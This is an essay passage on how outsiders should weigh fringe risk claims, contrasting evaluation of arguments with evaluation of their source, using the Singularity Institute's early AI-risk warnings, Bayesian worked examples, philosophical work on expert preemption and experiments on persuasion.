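# Evaluating arguments directly versus judging their source in fringe risk claims

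## The two methods and the Singularity Institute's claims

A fringe risk claim is a warning of serious harm that most of the relevant experts reject or ignore. An outsider has to decide how much weight to give it without being able to look up an answer that experts have agreed on after careful study. For example, a reader in 2010 might have come across a long series of essays arguing that an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human may kill everyone. Their author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had taught himself the subject and worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity in California. Most AI researchers did not share his worry.

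A reader can judge a claim by direct evaluation or by source evaluation. Direct evaluation means examining the argument and evidence offered for the claim, including whether the premises are true, whether the conclusion follows from them, and what a competent opponent would reply. Source evaluation means examining facts about the people who make the claim, such as their credentials, track record, endorsements and conduct, including how they treat their critics.

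Neither method is easy to apply to the Singularity Institute's claims. Checking the essays properly would mean working through parts of computer science, probability theory and evolutionary psychology, which would take months of evenings. Checking the author is quicker, but an outsider may not know which credentials count in a field that barely exists. Nearly every reader is a bounded observer, someone with limited time, knowledge and skill who must still decide how seriously to take a claim. Ignoring the warning is also a decision, and it does little harm if the warning is false but possibly a great deal if the warning is true and everyone else ignores it too.

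### Priors and likelihood ratios

Evidence from both methods can go into the same calculation. Suppose a stranger writes to a town's mayor to say that the dam upstream is about to fail. Before reading past the first line, the mayor can ask how often letters like this turn out to be right. Suppose the answer is one in a hundred. The mayor's prior probability is then one per cent, or odds of 1 to 99. A prior probability is the probability a person gives to a claim before looking at the particular evidence for it.

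The letter also describes muddy water seeping out at the foot of the dam, and the mayor drives up and finds it. Suppose such seepage appears at eight in ten dams that are about to fail and at one in ten that are sound. The seepage is then eight times as probable if the warning is true as if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is eight. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 8 to 99, or a probability of about 7.5 per cent. The mayor should now be much more worried than before, but should still think the dam will probably hold.

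Facts about the stranger enter in the same way. If true warnings come from dam engineers three times as often as false ones do, learning that the writer is a dam engineer triples the odds, to 24 to 99, or about 20 per cent. A fact with a likelihood ratio below one lowers the odds, as might happen if the mayor discovered that the writer had sent the same letter about five other dams, all of them still standing. Multiplying in this way works only if each new fact adds information that the earlier facts did not contain, and facts about a person often add none once the mayor can see the evidence itself.

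Choosing a prior is the main difficulty in a case like Yudkowsky's. Predictions that the world is about to end have a dismal record, and a reader who classes the essays with them will start from odds so low that hardly any argument could make the claims credible. Warnings about the hazards of a new technology have a much better record. The essays fit both descriptions, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which one to use.

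### The Institute from 2000 to 2010

Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring about superhuman AI as soon as possible. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed creating an institution to reach the Singularity, by which he meant the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. He founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000 with two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. According to MIRI's published history, its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In the same account, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that getting such an AI to share human values would be a separate problem, and the Institute turned most of its research to it.

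MIRI wrote this long afterwards, and the documents of the time make the turn look less sharp. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a detailed independent chronology, the Institute's tax forms gave its purpose from the beginning as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was the Institute's name for a superhuman AI whose goals are good for humanity. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, already treated it as an open question whether such a mind would be benevolent or hostile, and described features that were meant to make it benevolent. Yet that same spring, when the Institute became a tax-exempt charity, Yudkowsky, in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gave its long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching the "seed AI" that would become the first AI to surpass humans. (A seed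 AI is one that can understand and rewrite itself.)

So the early Institute meant to build the machine and to make it kind. By about 2003, Yudkowsky seems to have changed his mind about what would happen if somebody built it without taking special care over its goals. Timelines describes the change as a realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. By 2010 the Institute's stated mission was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology. The building work had also stopped. Ben Goertzel, a researcher in artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do the full range of intellectual work humans can, had until recently held the title of research director at the Institute. He reported in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) that its research group was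 not attempting any practical AGI work.

Most outsiders met these ideas through blogs. The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning, in November 2006, and over the next few years Yudkowsky wrote a long series of posts there on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. In February 2009 he used those posts to start a community site, LessWrong, and that April he completed the series, now known as the Sequences. AI was not always the main subject. According to a summary of the 2009 posts on LessWrong, the site banned discussion of the Singularity for two months, on the grounds that Overcoming Bias had lately given it too much room and rationality too little. But in its own review of 2009, quoted in Timelines, the Institute openly called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" (SIAI was the Institute's initials). Newcomers who came for advice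 on clear thinking were therefore getting it from Yudkowsky, and that advice would help them assess his own warning about AI.

The Singularity Institute was tiny. The best figures for 2010 come from notes that Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, published on his interview with Institute staff in February 2011. The staff put spending at around $500,000 a year and income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000. The investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000 of that income, between a third and a half. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and the president, Michael Vassar, about $60,000. Two other full-time employees earned roughly $50,000 and $36,000, and a programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month. The Institute also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which made a small profit.

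A reader in 2010 could not have seen those notes, but American charities file public tax returns, and the Institute's returns show much the same for earlier years. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), by a prospective donor with no ties to the Institute, reviewed the filings for 2002 to 2009. Its author had expected many small donations but found a handful of large ones; in 2007, three people gave a total of $323,000. The Institute's reserves would not have covered a year of operations.

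Its public appeals were on the same scale. Khan (2010), in *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*, passed one on to readers of a science blog. It aimed to raise $100,000 by the end of February, with other donors matching every dollar. In December the Institute launched another, for $125,000, with matching money from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, who ran a software start-up. MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) announced the following month that donors had met the target, bringing the total with matching funds to $250,000 for the year ahead.

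### What the Institute claimed

People who argued about the Institute in 2010 often asked whether "its claims" were true, as if there were only one. There were at least seven, and they run from a general statement about machines to a very particular one about where to send a cheque:

1. Machines can exceed human intelligence, in general and not merely at chess or arithmetic.
2. Somebody will probably build such a machine fairly soon. The Institute's website spoke of "the coming decades".
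3. An AI past a certain threshold would improve its own design, the improved version would find further improvements, and the process would quickly leave human abilities far behind. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". It is the starting point of the Institute's own summary of its case, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues' *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010).
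4. The outcome will be catastrophic unless the AI's designers have given it the right goals. Few of the possible minds that someone might build would care about people at all. Human values are also intricate, so that an AI which had picked up only some of them could still ruin the future. In the summary on LessWrong, a future without a detailed inheritance from human morals would contain "almost nothing of worth".
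5. Researchers can work out in advance how to make an AI Friendly, and they should do so before anyone builds AGI.
6. Money spent on this problem does more good than money spent elsewhere, including on other threats to human survival. MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) addressed itself to people interested in "optimal philanthropy", which it explained as getting the most expected benefit for humanity out of each dollar.
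7. The Singularity Institute is the right group to do the work, and so the right group to fund.

Several of these claims come in a mild and a strong version, and someone arguing for one can easily be heard as asserting the other. Yudkowsky and colleagues said they were making the case for taking the risks of AI seriously, which a person could accept while thinking disaster rather unlikely. Goertzel attributed a much stronger view, which he named the "Scary Idea", to the Institute's researchers and supporters. It holds that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to it, is highly likely to end the human race. He said he had found no clear statement of the argument anywhere and had pieced its premises together from what he had heard and read, so the strong version is partly a critic's reconstruction. He did not invent it, though, since commenters on his blog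 had been telling him they hoped his own AGI project would fail so that he would not kill everybody.

A reader can accept any of the seven claims without accepting those further down the list, and informed people stopped at different points. Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI, agreed that in the worst case it could wipe out humanity. He thought an intelligence explosion was possible but did not know how to estimate the odds. He did not believe that catastrophe was the likely result, and he doubted that anyone could design a provably safe AGI. Karnofsky, writing in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), accepted more of the Institute's claims. He believed that AI carried enormous risks and thought it a shame that so many people laughed off discussion of them, but he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. When a commenter pressed him on the value of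 reducing the risk of extinction, he replied that there was "an enormous gulf" between granting the importance of that goal and concluding that charities devoted to it were the best ones to support.

The gulf can be wide even for a reader who finds every step fairly convincing. If the reader gives each of the seven claims a probability of 80 per cent, assuming that the ones before it are true, the probability that all seven are true is about 21 per cent. For the first four, which are enough to establish that there is a danger in the coming decades, it is about 41 per cent. This reader can consistently think that the Institute is probably not the best place for a donation and that there is roughly a two-in-five chance that uncontrolled AI is on course for catastrophe. The Institute may still deserve some money, since a one-in-five chance of having found the best use for a donation might be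 better than other charities can provide.

The two methods also apply differently to different claims on the list. Yudkowsky's schooling or the Institute's bank balance is at most indirect evidence about whether a machine could redesign itself, because it only hints at whether he is likely to have reasoned well. But the claim that the Institute is the right group to fund is about the Institute itself, so a careful donor would want to examine its staff, accounts and past projects. Here, evaluating the source is a way of evaluating the claim directly.

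## How a good argument can make its author's credentials irrelevant

Once the mayor has seen the muddy water below the dam and understands what it means, the letter-writer's profession matters much less. Yudkowsky's 2007 Overcoming Bias post *Argument Screens Off Authority* offers a general explanation. He had an interest in the conclusion, since he was warning of a catastrophe without credentials and wanted people to judge his arguments instead of him. But the explanation is short enough for a reader to check, and it holds under conditions that he mostly stated himself.

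### The geologist and the delinquent

The post opens with two stories about Arthur. In one, Barry, a famous geologist, flatly asserts something surprising about rocks, and Arthur thinks it 90 per cent likely to be true. Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes, asserts something equally surprising, and Arthur gives it a 10 per cent chance of being true. In the other story, David and Ernie each make a surprising claim about physics. David explains his in detail, with references, while Ernie's explanation requires several leaps of faith. Both say this is the best case they could make to anyone. Arthur gives David's claim a 90 per cent chance of being true and Ernie's 10 per cent.

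So far, authority and argument have each moved Arthur by the same amount. Yudkowsky then gives Arthur the missing half of the evidence. Barry and Charles write out full technical cases that are equally good, and the references check out. David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials (perhaps both are physicists, perhaps both are clowns). If Arthur can follow the technical material, he should still find David much more credible than Ernie, but Barry at most slightly more credible than Charles. And if Ernie really has put everything behind his belief into his explanation, Arthur can almost completely ignore Ernie's credentials, however good they are. Once Arthur fully knows an argument, he has little left to learn from its author's authority, though if he knew only the authority, he would still want to hear the argument.

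### Why expert belief can add nothing

Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a garden sprinkler. It runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs the pavement is slippery 90 per cent of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should put it at 90 per cent, whether or not they also know that it is night. Night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler, so once they can see the sprinkler, knowing that it is night tells them nothing more about the pavement.

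Probability theorists call this screening off. A screens off B from C when, for someone who already knows A, learning B no longer changes the probability of C. The sprinkler screens off the night from the slipperiness. Yudkowsky proposes a similar chain for experts:

truth → quality of the argument → expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts who meet good arguments tend to change their minds ("In theory!", he adds). A reader who knows only that experts believe a claim can reason backwards along the arrows. There is probably a good argument somewhere, so the claim is more likely to be true. A reader who already has the argument doesn't need that inference:

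P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The equation follows from the absence of any other route. If truth affects expert belief only through the quality of the argument, then among claims with equally good arguments the experts will believe the false ones exactly as often as the true ones:

P(expert | argument, truth) = P(expert | argument, falsehood)

Expert belief then has a likelihood ratio of one, so it doesn't change the odds. Expert belief does not screen off the argument in the same way, because the truth affects expert belief through the argument but affects the argument without going through the experts.

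Other arrangements of arrows work differently. When someone rolls two dice, seeing the first doesn't help an onlooker predict the second. But if the onlooker also knows that the total is seven, a six on the first die means a one on the second. Knowing the total, which is in the middle of this arrangement, creates a connection between the two dice. Whether an argument screens off its author therefore depends on how the argument and the author's belief came about, not only on how strong each piece of evidence is on its own.

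### The chain in numbers

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 surprising claims, 100 are true. Good arguments exist for 80 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones. Experts, who for now have only the arguments to judge by, believe 90 per cent of the claims with good arguments and 20 per cent of the rest.

| What the reader knows | True claims | False claims | Chance that the claim is true |
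|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Experts believe it | 76 | 243 | 24% |
| It has a good argument | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| It has a good argument and experts believe it | 72 | 81 | 47% |
| It has a good argument and experts do not believe it | 8 | 9 | 47% |

Expert belief on its own raises the probability from 10 per cent to about 24. It doesn't raise it further because most surprising claims are false and lack good arguments, and these experts accept a fifth of those anyway. A good argument alone raises the probability to 47 per cent. Also requiring expert belief removes a tenth of the true claims and a tenth of the false ones, so the probability stays at 47. The bottom row is the one that matters to somebody defending a fringe risk claim because, if the chain is right, a reader who has found a good argument can disregard that the experts are unconvinced.

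But experts usually know things that an argument doesn't mention. Suppose that a well-argued false claim often has a flaw that specialists have met before, so they still endorse 90 per cent of the well-argued claims that are true, but only 45 per cent of those that are false. They then endorse 72 true claims and about 40 false ones, and a well-argued claim that they endorse is now 64 per cent likely to be true. Whether a claim is true now affects what experts believe independently of the argument, so their endorsement has a likelihood ratio of two even for a reader who has mastered the argument.

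The reader would learn more from a refusal to endorse. Of the well-argued claims that these experts turn down, 8 are true and about 50 are false, so the probability falls from 47 per cent to about 14. The lower figure is more relevant to a fringe risk claim, but it assumes that the experts have examined the claim and compared it with what they know. If they have never looked at it, their silence is weak evidence of a flaw, and the reader should stay close to 47 per cent.

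### What full screening off requires

Expert belief becomes completely irrelevant only if the reader understands the argument, the argument is complete, and it leaves out nothing relevant. The last two conditions are easy to confuse. An argument is complete if it contains every step and piece of support its author relied on, including anything the author took on trust from someone else. An author can honestly meet that standard and still leave out a decisive objection because they don't know of it.

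Yudkowsky made concessions on all of these points. He wrote that technical arguments are "just impressive noises" to a person who cannot follow them, and that whether to believe them then depends a great deal on who is making them. (People are often poor judges of whether they have followed an argument.) He also granted that arguments are very hard to reduce to pure mathematics, and that judging the strength of a step may take intuitions that a reader could acquire only through the same thirty years of experience as the expert. Good authorities are also more likely to know of counterevidence, and a reader can't make up for that by hearing the evidence they did consider.

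Yudkowsky concluded that in practice nobody can avoid relying on authority entirely. If he and E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote a classic defence of Bayesian probability, made the same statement about that subject, a reader should believe Jaynes slightly more, since fifty extra years of experience must count for something. But this holds only when everything else is equal. Yudkowsky wrote that "algebra trumps authority", and he had found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

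"Slightly" seems right for algebra, where a reader can check the working line by line and the usual objection is a mistake in one of the lines. It is less obviously right elsewhere. In the second version of the example, the experts' extra knowledge doubled the odds when they endorsed a claim and cut them to less than a fifth when they did not, even though the reader understood the argument perfectly in both cases. How much the experts' authority still matters depends on how much they know that the argument omits, which is hard for an outsider to see.

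Robin Hanson made a similar point in the comments under *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He wrote that full technical cases, presented to people who can understand them, exist only in a few technical fields, and that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. The chain treats "the argument" as a single thing, but the case that convinced the experts may differ a good deal from the version that reaches a reader. Yudkowsky replied that this was surely true, but he still thought that people by default give authority too much credence where they could partly evaluate the argument themselves, since experts also follow the herd and miss mathematical errors.

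He also made an exception for global warming. So many observations bear on it, he wrote, that a person who tries to check the evidence will be "even more doomed" than one who tries to decide which authority to trust. Many warnings of catastrophe also depend more on a large body of evidence than on reasoning a reader can check, such as algebra.

### Preemption

Some philosophers think that an authority's judgment should replace a layperson's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. This view is called preemption. Joseph Raz developed it for practical authority, using the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. They are supposed to act on the ruling, not add it to the considerations they were already arguing about. Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gave what is probably its clearest defence, and he has since extended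 it to book length in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026). The term "screening off" can be confusing here, because these writers also use it, but to mean that the expert's judgment screens off the layperson's reasons.

Grundmann's main example is a pupil, Sara, whose teacher tells her of Einstein's discovery that there is not always a fact about whether two events are simultaneous. Everything Sara has experienced suggests otherwise. But Einstein reasons better about physics than she does, and he has almost certainly taken the ordinary experience of simultaneity into account. If Sara combines that experience with his verdict, her view will differ at least slightly from his, and where it differs it is probably worse. She may be counting evidence he has already counted, using evidence he knows to be irrelevant, or weighing the evidence badly. So she should set her own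 reasons aside. Grundmann compares her to someone who sees objects that look red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on them. However vivid the red looks, it is no longer a reason to think the objects are red.

The numerical example supports his point about double counting. Suppose an expert has read the good argument and reports a probability of 47 per cent. A layperson then reads the same argument and multiplies the expert's odds by eight, because good arguments are eight times as common among true claims as among false ones. This raises the probability to 88 per cent, but the extra 41 points come from counting the same argument twice. The layperson should instead accept the expert's 47 per cent without adjusting it.

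The result is different if the layperson hears only that experts believe the claim. The layperson should then give the claim a probability of 24 per cent without seeing the argument, and 47 per cent after seeing that the argument is good. In the version where experts know of counterevidence, these figures are 27 and 64 per cent. The layperson cannot tell from a bare "yes" whether the claim is well argued or one of the poorly argued claims that experts also accept.

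Grundmann could reply that these people are not experts relative to this reader. On his definition, one person is an expert relative to another only if the first judges more reliably by the methods of the field. The reader in the example recognises good arguments without fail, while the experts believe a fifth of the claims that lack them. If the experts instead believed exactly those claims that had good arguments, and the reader had only a shaky sense of quality, the reader's own impression would add nothing to their verdict. This result, called preemption, follows from the same probability theory. Much of the dispute therefore depends on who judges the argument better, and in a technical field this will usually be the expert. Constantin and Grundmann make this point in *Epistemic Authority*, where they say that an authority's belief gives the layperson reason to think that it results from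 a superior evaluation of the layperson's own evidence.

Grundmann also limits preemption with three conditions. The layperson must have no reason to think that they hold evidence from the field that the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or that the same evidence allows more than one rational answer. Grundmann regards exceptions as unusual, as they are in Sara's case, but they are common with fringe risk claims. A reader who has studied an argument that the experts never read holds evidence that they lack, and reasonable people may well differ about a technology that nobody has built. A person could accept everything Grundmann says about Einstein and still feel free to weigh the Singularity Institute's arguments personally.

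The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption would leave people defenceless against an expert who says something absurd, such as a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. If the patient's own reasons no longer count, the patient has no basis for objecting. Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Grundmann thinks this fails if the only grounds for doing so are the medical reasons the patient has already set aside. He would let the patient appeal to knowledge from outside medicine, or to the number of other doctors who disagree. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey raises a more disturbing version of the problem, in which experts exploit the people who trust them. Telling people to disregard their own sense that something is wrong does seem a real drawback in these cases.

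### Does a person's own judgment replace the evidence?

Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, examined a related idea about a person's own opinions. Suppose a sensible woman studies some evidence and concludes that a claim is true. Because she is sensible, her conclusion is itself some evidence for the claim, both for her and for anyone else who hears of it. But if she counts both the original evidence and her conclusion, she seems to count the same thing twice. She could avoid this by letting the evidence screen off her judgment, or by letting her judgment screen off the evidence. Weatherson thinks the second option is wrong, and he argues that several prominent positions in the theory of knowledge rely on it, including the view that two equally competent people who disagree should give each other's opinions equal weight.

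One of Weatherson's arguments starts from a case that appears to support the view he rejects, that a person's judgment replaces the evidence behind it. The philosopher David Christensen describes a doctor who makes a diagnosis and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. The doctor loses confidence and rechecks his thinking, which seems right even if he had read the symptoms correctly. Weatherson replies with the case of Helen, a doctor twelve hours into a shift, when doctors are typically too cautious. A certain drug would probably benefit her patient but might do harm, and further tests would settle the matter. If her judgment and what she knows about tired doctors replaced the medical evidence, Helen ought to correct for her caution and give the drug without the tests. Weatherson calls that "a horrible breach of good medical practice", so the symptoms must still count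 despite what she knows about tired doctors.

Weatherson's other main argument is a regress. If a person's judgment replaces the evidence for it, they must judge again on the basis of that judgment. The second judgment should then replace the first, and so on until no evidence remains. Weatherson sees no reason for the replacing to stop after one step, as a defender might claim, instead of at the evidence itself. Someone who knows that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit should believe that it holds four pieces of fruit, whatever they have heard about their record at sums. Another defence would allow only judgments that a person could treat as evidence without having to revise them. Weatherson answers with the example of a baseball fan who knows that he is slightly overconfident. Under Weatherson's formula for the overconfidence, this defence would let the fan give a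 team only a probability of zero, a half or one, even when the team is clearly stronger but not certain to win.

These arguments do not refute preemption, because Einstein's verdict is new information to Sara and her own is not, so the regress never starts. They support a narrower point about the example, which is that a reader's own verdict belongs at the end of the chain, next to expert belief. A reader who has recognised a good argument should therefore be at 47 per cent, and should not go higher after noticing that they, a sensible person, find it convincing.

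Weatherson also limits how far people may trust their evidence when they doubt their own reasoning. He thinks a person can sometimes keep a belief based on a basic inference, such as an elementary step of logic, even after losing the right to be confident that the inference was sound. But to rely on other methods, a person needs grounds for thinking they work. If I don't know whether a kitchen scale is reliable, he says, I am not justified in believing what it shows. Working through a long informal argument about machines that do not yet exist is much more like using an untested scale than making a basic inference, so readers who doubt their own competence have less reason to accept its conclusion.

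### How people combine argument and source

People seldom face an argument as complete as the ones Arthur received. More often, they hear a report of evidence that they can't inspect. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, worked out how the source should count in that situation. In their model, the truth of the hypothesis and the reliability of the source both influence the report, just as the two dice both determine their total. The source's reliability has no bearing on the hypothesis until the report arrives, but then it matters a great deal. The content of the message cannot screen off the source, because the audience has only the source's word for that content.

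Doubt about a source limits how far its report can move anyone. Suppose a source has a 60 per cent chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, would send the same report half the time whether or not the claim was true. Even if the report describes conclusive proof, its likelihood ratio is only four (0.8 divided by 0.2). That raises an even chance to 80 per cent, and further detail about the proof will not raise it higher. A reader can get past this limit only by checking the evidence or finding out more about the source.

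Hahn and colleagues then tested whether people's intuitions follow this pattern. In their first experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues. In one, a man says that a new drug is safe because experiments have found no side effects. He had read about either one experiment or fifty, in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. The students rated how convinced his listener should be. Both the evidence and the source had large effects, and the source had the larger one. Strong evidence from a good source was more convincing than the two effects added together would make it.

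In the second experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates rated their own belief that an energy drink would give them energy, before and after reading a message from either a consumer watchdog or a circular email. A middling message, based on testimonials from sportspeople, changed beliefs significantly more when it came from the watchdog. The source made no significant difference for a strong message, which cited scientific tests on athletes, or for a very weak one about the tingle of the bubbles. The result for the strong message may not show screening off, for two reasons. Each combination of message and source had only 20 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The students also had no way to check the claims about the tests, so if they believed an anonymous email as readily as a watchdog, they were probably being too trusting.

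Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, ran a much larger experiment with real exchanges of argument. Each of the 955 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. They then discussed it for two rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to talk them out of it using facts and evidence. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor a more human tone significantly changed the size of the drop.

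Among participants told they were talking to an expert, 45 per cent later explicitly described a human and 21 per cent suspected an AI. Excluding the suspicious participants did not change the result, so seeing through the deception does not fully explain it. *Just the facts*, a separate experiment by some of the same researchers, varied the conversations in eight ways with 1,297 participants, and the effect persisted under most of the changes.

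Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts and evidence persuaded participants. They may be right, but the contrast between an AI and an expert is not much like the contrast between a delinquent and a geologist. If participants thought an AI was about as trustworthy as an expert, the two labels would be equally persuasive even to people who cared a great deal about the source. A better test would include a label that people distrust.

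A later experiment suggests that the AI label can sometimes play that part. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used much the same design for conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points when participants believed they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they believed it was a human, though the model had the same instructions in both cases. Credentials can't explain the gap, since the supposed human was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants saw the human as more neutral, and in an exploratory analysis this accounted for a good part of the difference.

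The researchers had expected the AI label to do better. They suggest that people are more wary of machines when their health is involved, and that attitudes to chatbots may have worsened since the earlier study. They also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Those people resembled the rest in age, education and initial belief, but if they were harder to persuade, excluding them would have made the human label look somewhat more effective than it was.

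## What a reader's own verdict is worth

The reader in the example of 1,000 surprising claims could always tell a good argument from a bad one, but no real reader can. A bad argument can also seem good, so a real reader's evidence is only that the argument convinced them. The weight of that evidence depends on how often arguments for true claims convince that reader, compared with how often arguments for false claims do.

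Suppose that one fringe risk claim in a hundred is true, and that a skilled reader finds 80 per cent of the arguments for true claims convincing and 20 per cent of the arguments for false ones. Out of 10,000 claims, 80 true ones and 1,980 false ones would convince this reader, so a claim that convinces the reader has about a 4 per cent chance of being true. The table shows how this chance changes for readers who are easier or harder to fool, if arguments for true claims still convince them 80 per cent of the time.

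| Share of false claims whose arguments convince the reader | Likelihood ratio of "this convinced me" | Chance that a convincing claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 20% | 4 | 3.9% |
| 5% | 16 | 14% |
| 1% | 80 | 45% |

The reader in the top row has learned almost nothing from the argument. To reach even odds, a reader would have to fall for fewer than one false claim in 120. Being convinced probably feels much the same in every row, so readers can't tell from the strength of the feeling which row they are in.

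Expert opinion also helps a reader who judges arguments imperfectly, though it added nothing for one who could judge them perfectly. Suppose that good arguments convince the reader 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 40 per cent. With the same 1,000 claims and the same experts, a claim that convinces the reader has a 16 per cent chance of being true. That rises to 33 per cent if the experts believe the claim too, and falls to 5 per cent if they don't. The experts still have no private information, but they judge arguments better than the reader does.

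### Selection for persuasiveness

Anyone who reads widely enough will eventually be convinced by a false claim. If one false argument in twenty convinces a reader, and the reader reads fifty, the chance that at least one convinces them is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. The reader will probably remember the convincing one and forget most of the rest, and may then treat it as a rare discovery.

Most people also get their arguments from others, who tend to pass on what convinced them. If a friend judges arguments exactly as the skilled reader does and forwards only the convincing ones, anything the friend sends has a 4 per cent chance of being true. The reader is certain to find it convincing too, so being convinced doesn't change that chance. Real friends have somewhat different tastes, so the reader's verdict still has some value. A newcomer whom an enthusiast had sent to the Sequences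 in 2010 was in roughly this position.

Authors also revise their arguments after seeing which versions persuade people. This helps both true and false claims, but true claims have less room to gain. If polishing raises the skilled reader's acceptance rate from 80 to 95 per cent for true claims and from 20 to 60 per cent for false ones, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.6. The reader now accepts more true claims, but their acceptance is weaker evidence that a claim is true.

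### Experiments on misjudgment

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics into social science and cultural studies in mid-career, and came to suspect that people there were too impressed by equations. He tested this in *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) with 200 American adults, recruited online, who had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. Each rated the quality of two real abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of people with criminal records. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random, that announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation. He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and it made no sense in either abstract.

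On average, participants rated the abstract with the meaningless equation about 5 points higher than the one without it. The difference was about 7 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences and 14 among those with degrees in other areas such as education. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not show this bias. Experience reading research did not seem to help, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

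These differences are modest on a 100-point scale, and rating a study's quality is not the same as believing its conclusion. Eriksson also acknowledges that something other than mathematical training might explain the contrast between the groups. But he describes an earlier experiment by Weisberg and colleagues that found a similar pattern. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological phenomena made them more satisfying to non-experts, while neuroscientists liked them no better or even less.

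If training protects people from bad arguments only in the subject they studied, a reader's error rate will vary within a work like the Sequences, which draws on several fields. A programmer might catch a bad step about software but be impressed by an equally bad one about natural selection.

### Epistemic learned helplessness

The blogger Scott Alexander concluded from his own record that in some fields he should not evaluate arguments at all. He made this case in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (January 2013, reposted in 2019), whose title adapts "learned helplessness", a psychological term for giving up after repeated failure.

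When Alexander was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and it seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had fallen for the book. Then the replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he changed his mind several more times as he read further responses from each side.

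He got out of it mainly by reading other crackpots. Several were nearly as clever as Velikovsky, and all of them seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. They variously traced Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and giant waves from a meteor strike, and these could not all be right. He therefore knew that at least some of the arguments that had convinced him were wrong, without having to settle any question about the ancient world. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history and would accept what professors of archaeology believed. If somebody now gives him a good argument that the professors are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but still refuse to change his mind.

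Alexander justifies this with the likelihood ratio. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, convincingness is no evidence either way, and he should keep his prior. That seems right, but it doesn't justify refusing, as he says he would, to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the argument was correct. A person who ignores a warning and keeps a prior of 1 per cent still thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of disaster. A chance that small may matter a good deal if the warning is about a dam, though it hardly matters for claims about the Early Bronze Age.

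Alexander applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about, and elsewhere he mostly trusts his own reasoning. He recommends a broader policy for most people. He thinks taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99 per cent of people 99 per cent of the time, because it lets a skilled talker argue them into anything. Refusing to believe anything that sounds weird protects them, though he notes that in some circles the weird belief is that astrology doesn't work.

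He doesn't want everyone to adopt the policy. He writes that people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but that they are also the only ones who can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong. They can then make that possibility familiar enough for other people to consider it.

### Whether laypeople should judge for themselves

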